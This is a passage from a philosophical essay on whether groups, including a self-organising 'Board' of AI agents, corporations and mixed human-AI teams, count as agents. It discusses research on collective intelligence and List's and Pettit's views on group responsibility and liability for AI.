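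He thinks the group was more than an aggregate, partly because nobody designed it and its conventions and projects survived as individual agents came and went. The agents also took on different roles, such as coordinator and recruiter, and treated the group's demands as reasons to act. One agent that had promised to take part in a costly experiment wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, then asked for a delay. Another agent told it "please honor commit", and it decided to do so. The second agent's message resembles the rebuke in Gilbert's example of two people walking together.

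But the Board had no stable membership, no single procedure for making decisions and no way for others to hold it responsible, so Grinbaum doesn't claim that it met the conditions for a corporate agent. The Board's most visible coordinator assigned many tasks but tried to delegate control, and other coordinators emerged.

This seems right, and List's category of common attitudes helps explain the middle ground. If the agents expected one another to follow the conventions, those expectations could guide their behaviour without any further agent. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them. The Board would fail Pettit's test, because nobody had the job of deciding which demand stood if two conflicted. It would easily pass on Veitas and Weinbaum's account, because it was a coalition that kept re-forming.

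The evidence is also limited because an agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour, and because the investigators relied partly on AI systems to select exchanges from records too long for anyone to read. Grinbaum does not establish how typical those exchanges were.

Within days, journalists were writing about a "swarm" and a "hive mind". Grinbaum argues that people make sense of such a mass of records by turning what many agents did into the story of one protagonist. This poses a difficulty for Tollefsen's argument that organisations have beliefs because we can successfully interpret them, because the story of a single agent was easy to follow even though the records showed no single decision-maker.

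### Experiments on conventions

Grinbaum summarises earlier experiments that showed some of these effects. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that populations of language-model agents can settle on a shared convention through local interactions, without anyone imposing it. Choi and colleagues (2025) found that the size of a majority, or how competent other agents seem, can systematically change an agent's judgement. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) found that agents that talk to one another can develop norms about enforcing norms.

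The first two findings concern agreement, which is not enough to make a group an agent, since drivers also agree to keep to the left without forming one. Enforcement comes closer to what Pettit has in mind, because some agents correct others, but a group can strictly enforce rules that contradict one another. A more revealing experiment would let a population develop two conventions, replace half of the agents, and then introduce a case in which the conventions clash. If the agents worked out which convention should give way and kept to that answer later, they would be acting somewhat like a board that reconciles its plans.

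Groups like these are also a problem for individualists. Rupert denies that companies have thoughts because those thoughts would duplicate their employees'. If AI agents have no thoughts, the Board's thoughts would not duplicate anything, so he would need a different reason to deny that it has any. He could say that the software explains everything and that nothing in the episode was thinking. If AI agents do think, individualists have to give up the claim that only people think, but they can still say that only individuals think. Rupert's point about structure would then apply to the Board as it does to Microsoft, since both act through members with their own decision-making systems.

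### Groups of people and AI systems

Many organisations are more likely to mix people with AI systems than to do without people. The Institute for Ethics in AI held a workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (Oxford, July 2025), on whether AI systems could be members of group agents and how this might affect a group's obligations and responsibility. David Storrs-Fox gave the opening talk, on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy.

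List and Pettit's reasoning about procedures doesn't depend on what the voters are made of. If a program replaced one of the three workers and gave the same answers, the company would still buy the guard. List also draws a parallel between group agents and AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But Pettit requires members to play their parts knowingly and to accept that others play theirs. If the program can't do this, it counts as equipment, not as a member. The company could still be an agent as long as its people kept its judgements consistent.

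It is harder for an organisation to answer for its decisions if its staff no longer understand the AI judgements behind them. Suppose a bank refuses a customer a loan because an AI system rated her as a poor risk, and she asks why. The bank can still answer for what it does if staff can find the reason, check it and overturn the decision. But if they can only repeat the rating, the bank can neither defend its position nor sensibly revise it.

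Veitas and Weinbaum describe a more extreme possibility, the decentralised autonomous organisation. In the version they discuss, a network of simple AI programs runs a business and pays people to do whatever the programs can't. Such an organisation might keep its promises more reliably than a board would, because its code would carry them out automatically. But it would do badly on the rest of Pettit's test if its code couldn't respond to a complaint.

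Legal and moral standing raise separate questions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sorts agency by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He rates how widely scholars accept each of the eight combinations:

| | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, legal | An adult who signs contracts (conventional) | An animal or AI system that can act in law (controversial) |
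| Individual, moral | An adult responsible for her actions (conventional) | An AI system responsible for its actions (controversial) |
| Collective, legal | Joint authors liable for libel (contested) | A corporation (conventional) |
| Collective, moral | A nation blamed for atrocities (contested) | A corporation or state held morally responsible (contested) |

Fourie counts an agent as human only if it is a person or a collection of people considered as such. A hiring panel made up of two people and an AI system would therefore be non-human, and so would the Board. This would put the Board in the same category of possible legal agents as corporations, the least disputed group agents in law, even though treating any one of the Board's members as a legal agent would be controversial.

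The typology can specify what kind of agency someone is claiming for a group, but it can't establish that the group is an agent. Fourie allows that, in debates about climate justice, people of a certain age might count as a collective moral agent, whereas List uses a generation as an example of a merely statistical group, whose members may share nothing but when they were born.

Fourie suggests that the law might one day recognise some AI systems as legal agents, in addition to holding their developers and owners responsible. Recognising a group like the Board would be harder than recognising a single system. A corporation has a registered name, directors and property, so a court knows whom to summon and what it can seize. The Board's membership changed, so a court would first have to decide which members to count as part of the group.

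## What the claim adds to the study of collective intelligence

Researchers have measured collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems, by giving groups problems and comparing their scores. They did not first have to decide whether groups are agents, so calling a group an agent is useful to them only if it helps with something the scores leave out.

### A general factor in group performance

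*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applies a method from intelligence testing to groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single score called the general factor, or g. Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in two studies to see whether groups show the same pattern.

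In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed, then played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a broader range of tasks and finished with an architectural design problem.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. The researchers then used factor analysis to find the score that best accounted for the differences between groups across all the tasks, which they called c. It accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the first study and 44 per cent in the second, while the next factor accounted for 18 and 20 per cent.

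These shares are less impressive than they sound, because the leading factor would account for 20 per cent of the variance even with five unrelated tasks. If k tasks all correlate with one another at r, the factor's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which is 42 per cent for five tasks and a correlation of 0.28. A stricter calculation, which excluded the variance specific to each task, reduced the shares to 31 and 35 per cent.

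More interestingly, c predicted how well groups did on the final task, while their members' intelligence hardly did. In the first study, c had a correlation of 0.52 with success at checkers, against 0.18 for the members' average intelligence, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. When 63 people did the design problem alone, their intelligence correlated with their scores at 0.33. Among groups doing the same problem, the correlation with average intelligence was again only 0.18. The correlation with c was 0.28, according to figures compiled in *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021).

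Groups had higher c scores if their members were good at judging emotions from pictures of people's eyes, and lower scores if a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c. The factor also appeared in groups that communicated only by text, where it explained 41 per cent of the variance, compared with 49 per cent face to face, according to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*. The eyes test predicted c equally well in both settings, so it may measure something broader than reading faces. Many people score close to the maximum on the test, so it distinguishes poorly between them, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*.

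### The dispute over the factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that the factor c explained little of the variation on many tasks. In the first study of 2010, for example, c had a correlation of 0.86 with the puzzle scores but only 0.38 with brainstorming. Squaring these correlations shows that c explained 74 per cent of the variance for the puzzles and 14 per cent for brainstorming.

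Crede and Howardson also suspect that some groups weren't trying. A group that isn't trying will do badly at everything, so a few such groups are enough to make scores on unrelated tasks rise and fall together. They add that some observations were clustered and so not independent, which may have had the same effect.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found strong support for a collective intelligence factor, c. It is the largest analysis of the factor, combining 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. How a group worked together predicted c best, followed by its members' skill and then its composition. Carnegie Mellon University described the way groups worked together as about twice as important as individual skill.

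In the same year, Rowe and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion. Across eight samples and 857 groups, they found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a separate task, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. The correlation for members' average intelligence, based on a smaller set of studies, was only 0.06. However, three earlier reviews had found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' intelligence and group performance, slightly higher than the figure for c. Rowe and colleagues also judged that about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

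Their most worrying finding is that every independent attempt to reproduce the factor failed at least partly, while every attempt by Woolley, her co-authors and their collaborators succeeded. Only seven of the 19 samples were independent. The analysis of 1,356 groups doesn't remove this worry, because Woolley and Thomas Malone, her co-author on the 2010 paper, helped to write it.

Researchers who accept the factor have also begun to divide it into parts. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed data from the same number of studies and groups and concluded that collective memory, attention and reasoning underlie the general factor. Their model worked especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to get used to one another.

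### Why the factor doesn't show that a group is an agent

Suppose we randomly chose many trios, had each person do all the tasks in a separate room, and added up each trio's scores for each task. The totals would correlate across tasks just as individual scores do, and factor analysis would find a general factor even though the people in each trio had never met.

Woolley and colleagues can answer that if c were only the sum of members' intelligence, it would have followed that intelligence closely, and it didn't. This is a good reason to think that c reflects something more, but that could still be the sum of other traits, such as effort.

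Even if c comes from the way members interact, a high score shows that a group is good at tasks, not that it has goals of its own. In these experiments, the researchers chose the goals, and the groups existed for a few hours. Pettit's beach rescuers might have scored very well without being an agent. An agent can also score badly, as a company might if it keeps its commitments and corrects its contradictions but is slow and unimaginative.

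The tests also don't measure consistency, one of the abilities that matter most to List and Pettit. The tasks are unrelated, so a group has little chance to contradict itself. Its answer to a puzzle, for example, has no bearing on its shopping plan. To measure consistency, researchers would have to ask connected questions on different days and see whether the group noticed when a new answer conflicted with an old one.

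### A simulation of two agents and a larger system

In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) try to connect what individuals do with how well the group performs. Like the flock simulation, their model uses active inference. It measures performance by free energy, the mismatch between prediction and observation, so a lower value means better performance.

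Two agents live on a ring of 60 cells. Neither knows where it is, and each has to work out its position from a faint chemical signal. One has a good sensor and the other a very poor one. Each has two targets: one that they share and one of its own. The researchers then added two abilities:

- **Theory of mind.** The weak agent watches where its partner goes, takes account of what its partner wants, and uses this to work out its own position.
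- **Goal alignment.** Both agents give up their private targets and pursue only the shared one.

They ran each of the four combinations 180 times:

| Model | Abilities added | Weak agent | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Slow and inaccurate | Baseline |
| 2 | Theory of mind | Settles faster than in model 1 | No apparent improvement |
| 3 | Goal alignment | Worse than in model 2 | Better than in models 1 and 2 |
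| 4 | Both | Clearly improved | Best |

In model 2, the weak agent became better at finding a target, but both agents still chose the private target about as often as the shared one. In model 3, the agents headed for the same place, but the weak agent had trouble finding it. The weak agent both pursued the shared target and found it efficiently only in model 4.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe the whole as a larger system that makes its own inferences. They imagine many copies of the pair, each in a separate environment, and treat the positions of all the agents as the system's belief about the world. They draw a Markov blanket around the system but leave its actions undefined, so it represents something, at least formally, but never acts on it. The pairs don't interact with one another either, so the system resembles an opinion poll more than an organisation.

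The system's score improves when agents end up where the system expects them to be, a place the researchers connect with the shared target. Telling both agents to pursue only that target was therefore very likely to raise the score. The researchers stress that collective performance emerges without outside incentives, but they also say they assigned the shared goals from outside for simplicity. They hope a later version will let agents develop shared goals themselves and let the system act on its surroundings. Such a system would have a much better claim to be an agent.

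Here, the agent description provides a common measure for the parts and the whole, which makes it easy to see that an ability can help one without helping the other. But counting how many agents reached the shared target would have shown much the same. The model is more useful for suggesting experiments on people. In most of the 2010 tasks, a group had a single goal. If the simulation is a good guide, sensitivity to other people should help a group much less when private rewards give its members different goals. Researchers could test this without deciding whether the group is an agent.

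### Does assuming goals improve predictions?

A c score may predict how well a group will do at a task, but not which task it will choose. Knowing what the group is trying to achieve helps predict that choice.

List argues that we should trust economists when they treat firms as agents. His argument depends on this kind of usefulness, because it applies only where we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without attributing goals to it. He even suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

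Economists' use of such models doesn't show that the models predict better than the alternatives, and List doesn't compare them. Forecasting a central bank's decisions would be a good test. Suppose that a committee of nine sets interest rates, has a target of 2 per cent inflation and publishes every vote. One forecaster assumes only that the bank wants to hit its target. A second predicts each member's vote from past votes and speeches, then adds up the predicted votes. A third always predicts no change, as a baseline for the other two.

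The comparison would be most revealing after three of the bank's members retired. The forecaster who models each member would have no voting records for their successors, while the one who assumes the bank has a goal could carry on as before. Assuming a goal would have been the better method if the bank kept responding to inflation in the same way, but modelling the members would have been better if policy shifted with each appointment.

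Success in this test would show that a model of the bank's goals is useful in practice, but it would not prove that the bank has a mind in addition to those of its members. The bank's decision depends entirely on its members, their information and their procedure, so a complete model of these would predict it at least as well as a model of the bank's goals. However, forecasters never have a complete model, and building one may take more effort than it is worth. An individualist could also say that the first forecaster succeeds because each new member accepts the 2 per cent target as part of the job.

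In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that the checks inside a large corporation prevent even a founder or chief executive from substantially changing its priorities. Researchers could test this claim in a similar way. If he is right, predictions based on a company's goals should still hold after the chief executive changes. If companies usually change direction when their leaders do, researchers would do better to study the leaders.

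### Corporations as artificial agents

Kuipers uses the definition of an agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading artificial intelligence textbook, which is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. He argues that corporations meet this definition and are also intelligent. They have goals, make plans and use their resources to carry them out. Some of their knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of their people. They draw conclusions through business processes, or by checking one person's proposal against the company's priorities.

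Kuipers's main evidence that a large corporation differs from the individuals in it is that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He says this would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent, though a tiny company may be indistinguishable from its owner. The example shows that Apple was not Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the people who outvoted him, since a band can also throw out its founder. Kuipers accepts that one could describe the firing as a political process among managers, but he thinks that process was how Apple made its decision, much as competing signals between neurons can determine what a brain does.

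List goes further and suggests that a company is a special case of an AI system, one that runs on people and rules instead of electronics. Companies and electronic AI systems both take in information from several sources, have to combine it consistently and must revise their beliefs when circumstances change.

Treating institutions as cognitive agents can help people repair them. The Bank of New England, for example, never put together what its tellers and their supervisor knew. Someone who treated the bank as a reasoner would see that it had both premises but never drew the conclusion, and would add a step that did so rather than dismiss a teller for carelessness and leave the fault in place. Most banks have since added such a step with software.

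An engineer who thought of the bank as a process rather than an agent could make the same repairs. Research on c also offers practical advice, such as giving everyone a chance to speak. The three factors that Kommol and colleagues propose suggest that a group with a poor memory needs different help from one that attends to the wrong things, and Wegner's work on transactive memory had already shown that help with memory can backfire. The agent description adds a standard for the whole organisation. Each department may work perfectly by its own measures while the company promises customers a product that it has told its suppliers it will stop making. We count that as a fault only because we expect the company to have one consistent position.

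### Holding groups responsible

In 1987 a car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank after leaving Zeebrugge for Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that its operator had very poor safety standards, and a commentator wrote that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. Yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, because the law required an individual to be found liable first.

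List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, calls this a responsibility gap. He warns against arguing that groups must be responsible because gaps are undesirable. For example, if an unforeseeable movement of pedestrians causes a stampede, people may be hurt without anyone, including the crowd, being to blame. A group can fill a gap only if it is fit to be held responsible, and List sets three conditions for this. The group must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgements, have access to the information it needs, and control what it chooses. He thinks a well-organised company can meet all three.

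Blame could instead be divided among the group's members, but List shows that simple ways of doing this fail. Suppose a board of five approves a dangerous plan by four votes to one. If we blame only people whose votes changed the outcome, we blame nobody, because the plan would still have passed three to two if any one of the four had voted against it. Blaming everyone who voted for the outcome works here, but it fails when a group derives its decision from votes on the premises. A panel of judges can then find a defendant liable even though every judge would individually have found the opposite.

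List mentions a better test for the first case, under which a director contributed if their vote was a necessary part of some set of votes sufficient to pass the plan. Any three of the four votes were enough, so all four directors contributed. An individualist could extend this to the judges, who each helped to establish a premise and accepted the procedure that turned the premises into a verdict. Some gaps may therefore come from using too crude a test of individual fault. The ferry company could be another example, since sloppiness at every level suggests that many people each did something slightly wrong. List replies that all these small faults together may still amount to less than we would expect one person to answer for if that person had run the ferry so badly.

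Holding the ferry company itself responsible also gives it a reason to change its procedures, because it then risks a fine or the loss of its licence. Disciplining one sailor would leave those procedures unchanged. List would go further and let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they could show in advance that they were fit to be held responsible.

### From companies to AI systems

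List applies a similar rule to AI. He would permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if they were fit to be held responsible for their actions, or if their legal representatives took on that responsibility. As a fallback, he suggests making owners or operators strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if they had done nothing wrong.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's article, raises three objections. One is that requiring AI to be a moral agent is too demanding. A medical system could save lives by diagnosing illnesses more accurately than doctors, even if it couldn't reason about morality, and regulators can test such a system and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Another is that strict liability makes people pay even when, by List's own account, they were not fully at fault. An insurance scheme that pays victims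 without assigning fault would avoid this.

The last objection is to the comparison itself. A company consists of its members, and some of them have agreed to take on legal responsibility for it. Nobody has that relationship with an AI system, so making a developer liable just applies the existing law of companies to the developer. List notices part of this difference when he says that a group's thoughts depend on its members in a way that an AI system's thoughts do not depend on its makers, who only helped to cause the system.

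This objection weakens the case for treating AI systems like companies, but leaves the case for blaming companies intact. The point about insurance is a bigger problem for List's view of both. If insurance had fully compensated the ferry victims' families, the remaining gap would have been that nobody had to explain the deaths or change how the ferries ran. A safety regulator might close that gap without deciding whether the company deserved blame.

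### What the description can hide

"Apple decided to fire Steve Jobs" is a reasonable summary for a newspaper, but it leaves out that some people at Apple defeated others. List accepts that members of a group agent may be in deep and lasting power struggles, and says that this doesn't count against its agency as long as we need the idea of agency to explain what the group does overall. That may be right, but a researcher who looks only at overall behaviour can miss a struggle until the losing side wins and the company reverses its policy. They may also mistake the winners' interests for the company's.

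Blaming a company can also give its managers an excuse. If "the company" is blamed for ignoring a safety warning, the person who ignored it may escape notice. Kuipers points out that people can easily set up dummy corporations to hide who is acting and who is responsible, and that companies can split, merge and own one another in ways that people can't. In List's view, individuals still answer for what they knowingly and willingly do when they carry out or authorise a group's actions or design the organisation, even when the group is also responsible. A court that followed him would have to investigate these people as well as fine the company.

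The description may also encourage claims to rights. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court extended free-speech rights to corporations' political spending. Kuipers thinks the term "legal person" causes confusion and would prefer "legal agent". He argues that corporations lack consciousness and so can't feel guilt or have a conscience. He adds that lawyers usually trace corporations' status as persons to an 1886 Supreme Court case, although the statement that they are persons appears only in a court reporter's note, which had no legal force.

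List distinguishes rights that something has because it matters in itself from rights it should have because they are useful to others. A university, for example, should have the right to own buildings and sign contracts because it needs to do both in order to teach. But he holds that only beings capable of experience matter in themselves, and that almost certainly no existing group is capable of it. Corporations should therefore have free speech only if it serves people's interests, and he doubts that it does. On his view, a court that fines the wrong company wrongs the people who bear the cost, but not the company. Someone persuaded by Schwitzgebel that the United States may be conscious could not dismiss its claims so easily.
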